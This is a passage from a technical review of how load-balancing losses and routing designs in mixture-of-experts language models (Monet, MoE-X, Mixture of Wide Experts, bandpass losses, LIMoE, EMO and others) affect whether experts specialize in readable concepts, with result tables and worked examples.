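It adds two terms based on the sum of a token's squared router weights, which is larger when a few experts hold most of the weight. The first rewards a large sum over all experts, to make routing more decisive. The second penalizes a large sum over the selected experts, to spread work across groups. On the selected experts, the terms have the same form with opposite signs, so their combined effect depends on their relative strengths. In a small language model, the first term improved prediction more but made loads slightly less even, while the second mainly improved balance.

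At a larger scale, Molodtsov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMoE on 58.5 billion tokens with and without their method. The method lowered perplexity on 10 of 11 kinds of text, for example from 39.9 to 37.3 on web pages. The coefficient of variation of the loads fell by 40%, from 0.257 to 0.153, but this corresponds to only a small increase in the effective number of experts, from about 60 to about 62.5 out of 64.

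Grouping also restricts which experts the router can combine. Choosing two experts from each of four groups of 16 allows about 207 million sets, about 5% of the 4.4 billion available without groups. The paper gives the loss of combinations as a reason for leaving out shared experts, but grouping removes more combinations than a shared expert would.

The evidence on specialization is brief. The experts' internal representations were less similar than in ordinary OLMoE, and in an image model different groups attended to different features, such as body parts or dark objects. The paper also proves that, with balanced usage, more decisive routing increases a measure of how much information an expert's identity gives about the token. But a router that assigned tokens to experts by an arbitrary fixed rule would get the highest possible value, so this measure doesn't distinguish concepts from arbitrary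 groups of tokens.

Distributionally robust training aims to make experts perform equally well rather than process equal numbers of tokens. For each expert, it multiplies the loss on each token the expert processed by the expert's router weight and the size of its output, then sums the results and divides by the number of tokens in the batch. Experts with a higher running average of this figure get more weight in training, which puts more emphasis on reducing the loss on the tokens they process.

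Dividing by all tokens in the batch is a drawback for rare concepts. Other things being equal, an expert with a tenth of the average load would need ten times the average loss per token to reach the same figure as an average expert. The method could therefore overlook a rarely used expert that predicts badly. Loads this low should be uncommon because training keeps a balancing penalty, but that penalty also keeps pushing experts toward equal use.

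The 10.3-billion-parameter model averaged 67.7% on the seven tests with this method, compared with 66.3% for the standard penalty. In a smaller model, losses varied 8.6% less across experts. Of the three, *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* gives the most direct evidence on specialization. The information shared between expert choice and text domain rose by 12.9%, and experts' advantage on their preferred domains rose by 30.2%. But the measure closest to concept alignment, the share of an expert's selections that came from its most common domain, rose by only 1.0%. The six domains were broad groups of benchmark questions, so the results provide little evidence about fine-grained concepts.

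### What large open models use

Large open models mostly use the simpler methods. DeepSeek-V3 and Trinity Mini rely mainly on biases, while Qwen3, gpt-oss-20b and Laguna M.1 were trained with penalties.

Developers also disagree about shared experts. DeepSeek has used them since its early MoE models, but Qwen3-235B-A22B has 128 routed experts per layer and no shared experts. Li explains that the Qwen model relies on global-batch balancing to let commonly used abilities develop among the routed experts.

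The methods that reward distinct experts or equalize other quantities have been tested much less. The largest model in the tests described here had about 16 billion parameters, and researchers only fine-tuned it. The largest model they trained from scratch had 10.3 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K2.

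## How architectures built for readable experts handle balance

Developers built most of the models described so far for efficient prediction, and researchers looked for concepts in them afterward. A few research groups have instead designed MoE layers with parts that a person should be able to read. The trouble that unequal concept frequencies cause in such a layer depends largely on whether training balances the readable parts.

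*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) builds 262,144 very small experts per layer by combining two sets of 512 components. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) proposes MoE-X, which has only eight experts and is designed to make the neurons inside them readable. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a layer that can combine thousands of experts on every input. The newest design, *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), gives each expert its own position in the layer's output vector.

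| Design | Part a person should be able to read | What training balances | Equal-use target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | One of 262,144 composed experts | Router weight on each set of 512 components | Softened: applies to components only |
| MoE-X | One neuron | Load on 8 experts | Kept for experts, absent for neurons |
| Multilinear MoE | One expert | Nothing directly | Avoided |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | One output position, written by one expert | Load on 768 experts | Kept, with a very weak penalty |

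### Monet balances components instead of experts

Monet builds on PEER, a layer from *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024) whose experts each have a single hidden neuron. To search them quickly, PEER identifies each expert by a pair of keys, one from each of two lists, and adds the two keys' scores to get the expert's score. The router finds the k best keys in each list, then runs the experts for the k best of the k² resulting pairs. With a million experts, it scores about 2,000 keys instead of a million. But PEER still has to store every expert. Park and colleagues calculate that a million of them would take 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model with vectors of 2,048 numbers.

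Monet saves memory by building its experts from shared parts. In one of its two versions, a layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves of small feed-forward networks, and expert (i, j) consists of first half i and second half j. The router selects several halves from each set and gives them weights that add up to one within the set. The layer then runs every combination of the selected halves and weights each resulting expert by the product of its two halves' weights.

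Training adds two losses to the prediction loss, each with a weight of 0.001. The uniformity loss pulls the components toward equal use:

L_uniformity = −(1/512) Σ log p̄ᵢ

Here p̄ᵢ is component i's average router weight over a batch. (The published formula leaves out the averaging, but the logarithm would otherwise be undefined for components with zero weight on a token.) The loss is lowest, at log 512 ≈ 6.238, when all components have equal average weights. The ambiguity loss rewards confident choices:

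L_ambiguity = 1 − the largest weight in the set, averaged over tokens

Monet averages both losses over the two sets and over several router heads, which make separate selections.

The uniformity loss penalizes moderate skew only lightly. If four concepts with 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% of the tokens each had their own component, the loss would be 2.03 instead of its minimum of 1.39. At Monet's weight, this difference adds 0.0006 to the training loss, about one eighteenth of what the Switch loss adds at its usual weight. But the logarithm, as in φ-balancing, adds extra pressure to send more tokens to rarely used components. This helps prevent dead components but also pushes unrelated tokens toward a component that serves only a rare concept.

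### Low losses with mixed experts

Neither loss depends on which concepts share an expert. Suppose each set has two components, which makes four experts, and a text contains four equally common concepts. The router puts 0.99 of its weight on one component in each set.

| Concept | Arrangement 1 | Arrangement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Expert (1, 1) | Expert (1, 1) |
| Program loops | Expert (1, 2) | Expert (1, 1) |
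| Diseases | Expert (2, 1) | Expert (2, 2) |
| Code comments | Expert (2, 2) | Expert (2, 2) |

In both arrangements, every component has half of the weight in its set, so the uniformity loss is at its minimum of 0.69. The ambiguity loss is 0.01 in both. Only the prediction loss could be lower in the first arrangement, where each expert has one concept. In the second, expert (1, 1) handles both anatomy and program loops, and two experts are dead.

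When topics differ in frequency, the uniformity loss can favor mixing them. Suppose medicine makes up 80% of the tokens and code 20%. With two components, giving each topic its own produces a loss of about 0.9. The loss falls to 0.69 if the router sends enough medical tokens to the code component to make up 60% of that component's tokens.

### What composing experts changes

Monet's uniformity loss applies to components, not to its 262,144 individual experts. Each component's equal share is 0.2%, so under perfect balance a concept that makes up 5% of the text requires only 26 components from each set, and 26 experts are enough to include them all. If the experts were balanced individually, each would have an equal share of 0.0004%, and the same concept would have to spread over at least 13,108 of them. With the loss on components, a concept with far less than 0.0004% of the tokens can also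 have an expert to itself, provided the other experts that use the same components make up the rest of those components' shares.

Concept frequencies are still skewed, but far fewer concepts reach the limit. If 262,144 concepts followed Zipf's law exactly, about 20,000 would exceed an individual expert's equal share, while only 39 would exceed a component's.

The drawback is that each component has to serve many concepts, so Monet can have readable experts without readable weights. Each component belongs to 512 experts, and even if every expert had a single concept, a typical component would process hundreds. In the first arrangement above, all four experts are pure, but one of the first halves processes both anatomy and program loops.

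Park and colleagues give examples of experts for chemical compounds, US states and Bayesian statistics. They contrast the Bayesian expert with one they label "Bay Areas" to show that experts respond to meaning, not just the letters "Bay". However, seven of the ten strongest tokens listed for "Bay Areas" are the word "Water" in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority", so the label describes only part of what the expert does.

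About 32% of Monet's experts had a router weight on one of 14 exam subjects that was at least twice as high as on any other, while none of OLMoE's did. History had 118,407 such experts and psychology had 17,694, so using the components evenly did not give subjects similar numbers of experts.

Removing the specialists had fairly selective effects. In a version trained on code, removing the Python experts lowered the success rate on Python problems by 30.6 points and on other languages by an average of 1.1. There were three times as many JavaScript experts, but removing them lowered the JavaScript success rate by only 9.1 points. These results show that groups of experts hold separable knowledge, which is weaker than each expert having one concept.

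### The Monet ablation

Park and colleagues varied the weight of the two losses together in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. In the table, the third and fourth columns are derived from the published losses, and the last column is the average score on eight benchmarks.

| Weight of both losses | Uniformity loss | Excess over the minimum | Average largest weight | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
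| 0 | 6.433 | 0.195 | 0.39 | 0.505 |
| 0.0002 | 6.347 | 0.109 | 0.42 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 6.280 | 0.042 | 0.50 | 0.510 |
| 0.005 | 6.262 | 0.024 | 0.74 | 0.502 |

The components did not collapse even without the losses. If their average weights were log-normally distributed, an excess of 0.195 would correspond to about 350 effective components out of 512, and an excess of 0.042 to about 470.

Monet's selection method may explain this. It uses batch normalization instead of sorting the scores to find the top k. Batch normalization usually rescales each component's scores to have the same average and spread across a batch, so a fixed threshold selects each component for a similar share of tokens, much like the threshold routing described earlier. If so, Monet has a second balancing mechanism that stayed on throughout the ablation.

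The benchmark scores barely changed, so they give little reason to prefer one setting. The ablation does not show how balancing affects monosemanticity, because it did not measure how readable the experts were. Measuring readability would not have isolated the effect of balancing either, because the two losses changed together and greater confidence could have offset any harm from more even use.

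### MoE-X looks for concepts in neurons

MoE-X runs two of its eight experts on each token, so under equal load each expert processes a quarter of all tokens, which is too many for an expert to match a narrow concept. But equal load across experts doesn't require equal activity among neurons. Each expert in the chess-playing models that Yang and colleagues trained has 2,048 neurons, and a neuron for a rare concept can stay inactive on nearly all the tokens its expert processes.

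The design tries to keep most neurons inactive. Its experts use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and its router selects the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose of an MoE layer, so the router estimates the number from the average μ and spread σ of the neurons' inputs:

expected active neurons = number of neurons × Φ(μ/σ)

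Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An expert with 2,048 neurons and a μ/σ of −1 would have about 325 active neurons, and one with a μ/σ of −2 would have about 47, so the router would rank the second higher. The estimate worked well in practice, with a correlation stronger than −0.95 between an expert's score and its number of active neurons.

Yang and colleagues balance the load in MoE-X with the Switch loss at a weight of 0.001, a tenth of the usual value. MoE-X has no separate router matrix because it computes μ and σ from the experts' own weights, so the balancing gradient can lower an overloaded expert's score only by changing the expert itself. This change makes more of the expert's neurons active, which is the opposite of the design's purpose. The gradient also makes underused experts sparser, so the net effect on readability could be positive or negative.

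Chess provides a known set of concepts to test for, such as whether there is a white knight on a given square. Coverage is the F1 score of the neuron that best detects each combination of piece and square, averaged over all 768 combinations. Reconstruction measures how well the most precise neurons together recover the whole board.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
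| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet (two versions) | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary MoE with the sparsity router | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Ordinary MoE with ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

An ordinary balanced MoE already scored well above the dense model, and most of the further gain in reconstruction came from ReLU, not the router. Starting MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model also helped, since a version trained from scratch scored only 0.398 and 0.657. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of balancing, because Yang and colleagues report using the same balancing weight, 0.001, for all their MoE models.

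PEER and Monet scored below the dense model on both measures, despite having by far the smallest experts. Yang and colleagues suspect that the paired keys are the cause, because they tie the scores of different experts together. In Monet, for example, routing a token to experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) also routes it to (1, 2) and (2, 1). The chess result comes from one small test, but it gives reason to doubt that splitting a layer into enough experts makes them readable.

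*Interpretable by Construction*, a 2026 status report on the forum LessWrong, describes similar difficulties with an architecture based on PEER and Monet. Without supervision, pools of experts came to specialize in code, biomedical text and academic citations, but the author had not yet shown that single experts are monosemantic. A commenter pointed out that experts can carry meaning jointly. One expert might indicate a dog when it runs alone and another a cat, while the two together indicate a bird. The architecture allows up to 12 experts per layer on each token, and the author proposed checking whether pairs of them run together in patterns that their separate activity doesn't predict.

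### Multilinear MoE does without a balancing loss

*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* reports that its layer needs no balancing loss. The layer stores all the experts' weights in a compressed, shared form, so it can compute a weighted sum of every expert's output without running the experts one by one, and no GPU has to wait for a popular expert. A dead expert also wastes few parameters. In one version, an additional expert takes 512 parameters, while a separate matrix of the same dimensions would take 768,000. The paper therefore treats having too many experts, some of them dead, as better than having too few.

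Batch normalization should still help with balance in the design's image models, which apply it to the router's scores, as Monet does. It removes the part of an expert's score that is the same for every token, and with it any constant lead, although batch normalization often includes a learned offset that can restore one. The language models instead use layer normalization, which rescales the scores within each token and leaves a constant lead in place. In both cases, the router then turns the scores into weights with entmax, which works like softmax but sets the lowest weights to exactly zero.

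In image models fine-tuned on ImageNet, expert usage was fairly even, although some experts never had a weight of 0.5 or more on any image. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are almost equally common, so a layer that divided them evenly among its experts would have balanced loads without any balancing mechanism. The result therefore doesn't show that the design can work without one when some concepts are much more common than others.

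The paper measures how many classes depend on an expert by removing the expert and recording the fraction of accuracy lost on each class. The polysemanticity score is the distance between these losses and a perfect result, in which one class loses all its accuracy and the others lose none. For example, if one class lost 80% of its accuracy and another lost 60%, the expert would score √(0.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.63. The paper does not count experts whose removal changed nothing.

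The average polysemanticity score fell steadily in two image models as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. This would be expected if a shortage of experts causes polysemanticity, because dividing 1,000 classes evenly gives each of 32 experts about 31 classes, but each of 1,024 experts only about one. Entmax produced less polysemantic experts than softmax when there were many experts, and batch normalization also reduced polysemanticity.

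The batch normalization result is some evidence that preventing any expert from having a constant lead in scores can make experts more specialized. But normalization also gives every expert's scores the same spread, which could affect how experts specialize. The paper also did not compare normalization with an ordinary balancing loss.

The evidence on text is thinner. Versions of GPT-2 with 256 experts per block predicted almost as well as a dense model with the same number of parameters (losses of 2.886 and 2.893, compared with 2.876). Some experts responded to compound adjectives or comparison operators, while others mixed themes. In a larger version with 2,048 experts, activating selected experts steered the model toward subjects such as the weather or programming, but many others had no such clear effect.

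### One expert for each output position

In an ordinary MoE layer, every selected expert can change every number in the output vector. In Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE), each expert reads the whole input vector but writes only one number, at its own fixed position. Different experts' outputs are therefore always orthogonal, whereas the orthogonality loss described earlier only encourages orthogonality. The largest MoWE models have 768 experts per layer, one for each number in the output vector, and the router selects 38 of them per token.

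Mankash and colleagues trained two models of each type on 10 billion tokens of science and code. To measure readability, they used a language model to describe each output position from the 20 passages that activated it most strongly and to score the description on the next 20. They then repeated the scoring with a description written for another position:

specificity = (score with its own description − score with another's) / (1 − score with another's)

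A description broad enough to fit almost any position has a specificity near zero. A control experiment rotated the output vectors at random, which keeps the information but mixes the positions together.

| | Dense | Standard MoE | MoWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 2.452 | 2.22 | 2.417 |
| Specificity | 0.375 | 0.268 | 0.523 |
| Specificity after random rotation | 0.375 | 0.289 | 0.384 |

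MoWE was the most readable model. It predicted slightly better than the dense model but much worse than the standard MoE, which used 3.3% more computation per token and a third more parameters. The test examined output positions that all the experts share, so the standard MoE's low specificity doesn't mean that its experts were mixed.

A smaller experiment supports the idea that the location of the outputs made the difference. Mankash and colleagues trained a standard MoE and MoWE on data from 32 known causes, using the same balancing penalty for both. The choice of experts gave about the same amount of information about the cause in each model (2.97 and 3.01 nats, where perfect identification of 32 equally common causes would give 3.47), but MoWE's output positions were more closely tied to single causes.

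In MoWE, people interpret the same experts that training balances, so equal use should restrict readability more directly than in Monet or MoE-X. Under equal loads, each expert processes 38/768, or about 5%, of all tokens, and most narrow concepts account for far fewer. The specificity score doesn't measure what an expert does on most of these tokens, because the 40 test passages come from the strongest responses in 1,024 text sequences. An expert could produce large outputs for one concept and small outputs for everything else it processes.

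### How strongly to balance

Mankash and colleagues combine a balancing penalty, weighted at only 0.0001, with a z-loss, which discourages very large router scores. They chose this combination after comparing settings in smaller models with 512 experts and k = 26. The table shows expert usage in one of the later layers, with the effective number of experts computed from entropy.

| Balancing method | Training loss | Effective experts | Busiest load ÷ average |
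|---|---|---|---|
| Z-loss only | 4.1626 | 28 | 19.69 |
| Penalty of 0.0001 and z-loss | 4.1186 | 474 | 2.73 |
| Penalty of 0.0001 and router bias | 4.1352 | 472 | 2.97 |
| Penalty of 0.05 | 4.1624 | 501 | 1.80 |

When 26 of 512 experts run on each token, an expert's load can be at most 512/26 = 19.69 times the average. With only the z-loss, the busiest expert reached this maximum, so it ran on every token, and nearly the same 26 experts ran each time. This collapse hurt prediction no more than a strong balancing penalty did. The best setting was a light penalty between these two, which had a small weight but still left expert usage close to equal.

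In a larger model with 768 experts, a penalty of 0.01 gave a loss 0.15 higher than the light setting. Leaving the router untrained for the first 150 million tokens, to encourage broad use early in training, also hurt performance. It kept usage roughly equal but raised the loss at 300 million tokens from 4.71 to 5.77.

Neither these runs nor the experiments on the other designs isolate how using experts equally affects monosemanticity. That would require changing only the balancing and then measuring how readable the experts are. The closest test, also by Mankash and colleagues, measures whether routing follows known clusters. Each example activates features from one of 16 clusters, and a MoWE model with 16 experts and k = 2 has to reconstruct them. Only the balancing penalty and the z-loss vary.

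| Balancing method | Exact reconstructions | Information about the cluster (nats) | Effective experts per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| Penalty of 0.0001 | 97.4% | 1.56 | 4.1 |
| Penalty of 0.0001 and z-loss | 97.1% | 1.33 | 5.3 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 96.7% | 0.63 | 9.5 |
| Penalty of 0.05 | 94.7% | 0.31 | 12.3 |

Without balancing, each cluster used only about two experts, but these were the same two for every cluster. The experts had therefore not specialized by cluster, and knowing which experts were chosen told us almost nothing about the cluster. The weakest balancing penalty separated the clusters best, and stronger penalties spread each cluster over most of the layer.

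If the clusters were equally common, balancing the loads did not require this spreading. Each cluster could have had its own pair of experts, with every expert in two pairs, and the loads would have been equal. The choice of experts would then have identified the cluster perfectly, giving 2.77 nats of information. Strong balancing did harm even though equal use was compatible with specialization, as in the experiments with six artificial sources, so the damage must have come from how the penalty affected training rather than from the goal of equal use.

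## Usage ranges and document-level expert pools in place of equal shares

Most of the penalties described so far apply as soon as an expert's usage differs from an equal share. A more lenient method could penalize an expert only when its usage falls outside an acceptable range. It could also balance usage only across documents, so that each document can rely mainly on a few experts.

### A floor and a ceiling on usage

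Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, propose a bandpass loss, which is zero while every expert stays between a floor and a ceiling:

L_bandpass = (1/N) Σ [ max(0, floor − Pᵢ)² + max(0, Pᵢ − ceiling)² ]

Pᵢ is expert i's average router weight over the batch, as in the Switch loss. With 256 experts, the floor is 0.05% and the ceiling is 0.40%, so an expert with an average weight of 0.2% adds nothing to the loss, even though it gets only about half of an equal share.

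They trained small language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In one comparison, with 128 experts per layer, they used either the bandpass loss or the squared coefficient of variation (CV²) of the average weights, which is much like the importance penalty from 2017. They also varied whether the loss counted padding, the filler tokens that bring short sequences up to a fixed length. Padding made up about 24% of the batches.

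| Balancing loss | Padding counted | Perplexity | Dead experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV² | Yes | 13.40 | 12% |
| CV² | No | 13.28 | 9% |
| CV² with a ceiling | No | 13.08 | 6% |
| Bandpass | Yes | 13.19 | 19% |
| Bandpass | No | 13.04 | 6% |

Ignoring padding did more to prevent dead experts than the choice of loss did. With padding included, the bandpass loss left more dead experts than CV² did. CV² with a ceiling did almost as well as the bandpass loss, so the floor seems to have added little. Ternovtsii and Bilak also found the ceiling more important than the floor, and perplexity kept improving as they lowered the ceiling toward an equal share.

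The reported share of dead experts fell from 30–32% in earlier models to 0–6% with the final settings. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bandpass loss, because the earlier models differed in other ways and one already used a bandpass loss with a different range. The share of dead experts also depended on the number of experts per token (k). With 256 experts and the bandpass loss, a model that started training with k = 1 and moved to k = 2 had 16% dead experts, while models that started with k = 2 and moved to k = 4 had none.

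### Did the range make experts more coherent?

The same experiments compared an ordinary linear router with one that scores experts by the cosine similarity between a token's vector and a learned vector for each expert. To measure coherence, Ternovtsii and Bilak took the top 20 tokens for each expert and used a separate language model to compute how similar their meanings were.

| Router | Experts per token during training | Perplexity | Internal cohesion | External purity |
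|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1, then 4 | 12.45 | 0.250 | 0.361 |
| Cosine | 1, then 4 | 12.57 | 0.232 | 0.362 |
| Linear | 2, then 4 | 12.57 | 0.240 | 0.325 |
| Cosine | 2, then 4 | 12.52 | 0.219 | 0.326 |

They conclude that the training recipe, not the routing function, drives specialization. Purity is nearly identical for the two routers in the table, which supports the point about routing. Starting with one expert per token gave higher purity, so that part of the recipe matters. But all four models used the bandpass loss, so the comparison can't show whether a usage range makes experts more coherent than an ordinary penalty does.

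The coherence measures are also poor indicators of what people would call a concept. Three language models rated the most characteristic tokens of 2,041 experts, and their ratings barely correlated with internal cohesion (−0.05 to −0.14). The models classed 44–54% of the experts as syntactic, handling tokens such as punctuation, suffixes or function words, and only 18–37% as topic specialists.

### How much freedom the range allows

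With 256 experts, an equal share is 0.39%, so a ceiling of 0.40% is only about 2% higher. If every expert were at the ceiling, the weights would add up to 102.4%, which is 2.4 percentage points more than the required 100%. An expert at the floor is 0.35 points below the ceiling, so at most six experts can be at the floor while all the others stay in range. Even the least equal distribution within the range has about 251 effective experts.

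The range is therefore close to equal use, but it applies to router weights, not load. Suppose four experts have a weight of 0.40% on every token and the other 252 have about 0.39%. With k = 4, those four run on every token and the rest receive none, yet the bandpass loss is zero because every expert's weight is within the range. This case is extreme, but the trained routers did spread their weights widely. In the cosine models that started with k = 2, a token's weights were about as spread out as equal weights on 160 experts, though only four experts ran. Loads could thus differ much more than the range suggests.

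The loss as printed is also very weak. An expert with 5% of the weight, more than 12 times the ceiling, adds only about 0.000003 to the training loss, even with this loss's coefficient of 0.4. The Switch loss, at its usual coefficient of 0.01, would add about 0.005. Unless the code rescales these quantities, usage could leave the range with almost no penalty.

The same researchers later kept nearly all experts in use without setting a usage range. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) used the Switch loss at a weight of 0.05 for models with 1,024 experts per layer. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) then analyzed models of this design and found only three dead experts among 8,192. Usage was far from equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts are used equally and approaches 1 when a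 few get nearly all the usage, was 0.56 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last. In a layer of 256 experts with every load between 0.05% and 0.40%, the Gini coefficient could not exceed about 0.02.

Judging by the words their outputs promote, about 15% of these experts clearly handled a single category, such as European capitals or words for earlier and later. Around 65% were moderately polysemantic. Each expert had only one hidden neuron and usage was uneven, but this was not enough to make most of them monosemantic.

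### A range that would fit skewed concepts

Suppose a text has 256 concepts whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and a layer with k = 1 gives each concept its own expert. The most common concept then has 16.3% of the tokens and the rarest has 0.064%. Every expert would be above the floor of 0.05%, but the experts for the 40 most common concepts, which together account for 70% of the tokens, would exceed the ceiling of 0.40%.

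To fit this distribution, the ceiling would have to be about 42 times an equal share instead of 1.02 times. With the flatter curve that Ayonrinde fitted to SAE latents, the most common of 256 concepts would have 3.6% of the tokens, so a ceiling of about nine times an equal share would be enough. A ceiling this high would allow unequal work across experts, so engineers would have to even out the hardware load by other means, such as copying busy experts.

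The floor would also need a wide balancing window. The batches in these experiments held at most 32,768 tokens, and only about 21 of those, on average, would belong to the rarest concept. Concepts tend to cluster in particular documents, so many batches would contain none of its tokens. A floor applied to every batch would then push unrelated tokens toward that concept's expert.

The bias from loss-free balancing could keep each expert's load, rather than its router weights, within a range. The training program would lower an expert's bias only when its load exceeded the ceiling, raise it only when the load fell below the floor, and otherwise leave it unchanged. The experiments with the bandpass loss don't test a range on load. Their finding that lower ceilings improve perplexity is some evidence against one, but it comes from small models and doesn't show how lower ceilings affected specialization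 by concept.

### A minimum number of experts for text and images

Another way to loosen the target of equal shares is to require that each kind of input use a minimum number of experts. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2022) developed this approach in *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* for a model that learns to match images with their captions, using the same experts for both. Its training data contained 3 to 17 times as many image tokens as text tokens.

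Ordinary balancing failed in this setting because it counted all tokens together. The router could send every text token to one expert and still balance the total by spreading image tokens to compensate. That expert then exceeded its capacity limit and dropped most of the text. In one standard setup, the router could bring the importance penalty to within 0.5% of its minimum while dropping all text tokens.

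Mustafa and colleagues added two losses based on entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when weights are spread evenly and low when they are concentrated. They computed the losses separately for text and images:

L_local = the average of H(p(x)) over the tokens x of one modality

L_global = max(0, τ − H(p̄))

Here p(x) contains a token's router weights, and p̄ is their average over the modality. The local loss concentrates each token's weights on fewer experts. Used alone on text, it made the router send all text tokens to one expert. The global loss prevents this by requiring some spread across experts, but it drops to zero once the entropy of p̄ reaches the threshold τ.

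Reaching an entropy of τ = log S takes at least S experts. With S = 9, nine equally used experts are enough. If one expert takes half of the text, at least 21 others must share the remaining half to reach the same entropy. The loss therefore permits unequal use, but only if more experts are used.

In a small version of the model with 196 image tokens for every 16 text tokens, accuracy on ImageNet without training on its labels was 57.2% with the entropy losses and 17.5% with ordinary balancing. The entropy losses also did better when image and text tokens were equally common (40.7% versus 26.8%), so unequal frequency was not the only problem.

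When Mustafa and colleagues varied the text threshold, the number of experts used for text followed it closely. Accuracy stayed about the same unless the threshold was very low. This suggests that a minority group of tokens needs several experts but doesn't need to be spread equally over all of them. The image threshold made no difference because images always used most of the experts.

LIMoE's method is hard to extend from modalities to concepts because it is always known during training whether a token comes from an image or a text, but not whether it belongs to anatomy or geography. LIMoE also combined its entropy losses with ordinary balancing losses, which still pushed somewhat toward equal total use of the experts.

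### A successor that evens out each modality

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Relax Within, Balance Across*, examined what happens to balanced multimodal models when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a layer has two experts, with 80% of image tokens going to expert 1 and 80% of text tokens going to expert 2. The loads are equal if half of the tokens come from images. If the share of image tokens rises to 80%, expert 1's load becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. More generally, if the loads are equal when images supply a fraction a₀ of the tokens, then at another fraction a

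load − equal share = (a − a₀) × (image load − text load)

for each expert. The same formula applies to any two groups of tokens, such as code and fiction. A layer with specialized experts can thus be balanced in training and unbalanced in use.

The ReBA method removes much of this specialization. It applies a Switch-style loss to image tokens and text tokens separately and weights each loss by that modality's share of the tokens. Every image counts equally in the image loss, however many tokens it has. Only the average over images has to be balanced, so different images can favor different experts.

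Wu and colleagues built their main test model by splitting each feed-forward network of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model into four experts. They fine-tuned it with each loss and measured how much the load varied when each request contained four images. The coefficient of variation was 0.349 with ordinary balancing, 0.328 with losses like LIMoE's and 0.124 with ReBA. Task scores were similar.

ReBA allowed individual images to specialize in their use of experts, but they did so only a little. The coefficient of variation within single images fell from 0.48 to 0.21, so each image used the experts more evenly. Differences between images accounted for a larger share of the remaining variation. The more even load is good for hardware, but these results don't show that experts became more closely tied to concepts.

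### One pool of experts per document

*EMO* applies a similar idea to language, and it actively restricts each document to some of the experts. Tokens in a document usually concern the same subject, so document boundaries give a rough grouping by subject without any labels. In each MoE layer, training works as follows:

1. Draw a pool size d at random, between k and the number of routed experts.
2. Average the router weights of all tokens in the document, and put the d experts with the highest averages in the pool.
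3. Set every token's weights for the other experts to zero, and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to one.
4. Send each token to the k highest-weighted experts in the pool.

Suppose a document has three tokens, a layer has four experts, k = 1 and d = 2.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
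| Token 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. Token 3 would normally go to expert 4, which is outside the pool. Its rescaled weights are 0.25 for expert 1 and 0.75 for expert 2, so it goes to expert 2. The main loss then trains expert 2 on this token, along with the other tokens from that document.

The pool depends on the whole document, including tokens after the one the model is predicting. This could leak some information during training, as in expert-choice routing, although one pool per layer carries much less than a separate choice for every token.

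EMO still uses the Switch loss, at ten times the usual weight (0.1), so the target of equal shares remains. The loss counts loads over many documents at once, so balancing doesn't work against the pools. With 127 routed experts and k = 8, equal shares require each expert to process about 6% of all tokens. Most subjects supply less than that, so most experts have to belong to the pools for several subjects.

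Randomizing the pool size during training affects how well the finished model works with different numbers of experts. In a shorter training run, a version that always used pools of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts kept, but only 33.6% with all of them. The version with random pool sizes scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

### Running EMO with a fraction of its experts

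The researchers trained EMO and a standard MoE on 1 trillion tokens each. Both models have 14 billion parameters and use 1 billion per token. For each subject in MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, they kept only the experts with the highest average router weights on a small sample of questions.

| Experts kept | Drop for EMO | Drop for the standard MoE |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
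| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

On MMLU alone, EMO scored 42.8% with all its experts, 41.4% with a quarter of them and 39.9% with an eighth. Random guessing scores about 25%, so a drop of 15 points would leave the standard model barely better than chance. One sample question with a few worked examples in the prompt was enough to choose a good set of experts.

These averages leave out the "other" categories, which mix many subjects. In a shorter training run, small subsets of EMO did worse on those categories than models of the same size trained from scratch. The researchers see this as a sign that abilities are localized in groups of experts, and the result fits that explanation. It also means the small drops apply only to tasks with a definite subject.

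*EMO* describes the full model as matching the standard one, but the scores show a modest cost on some tests.

| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five generative tasks | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

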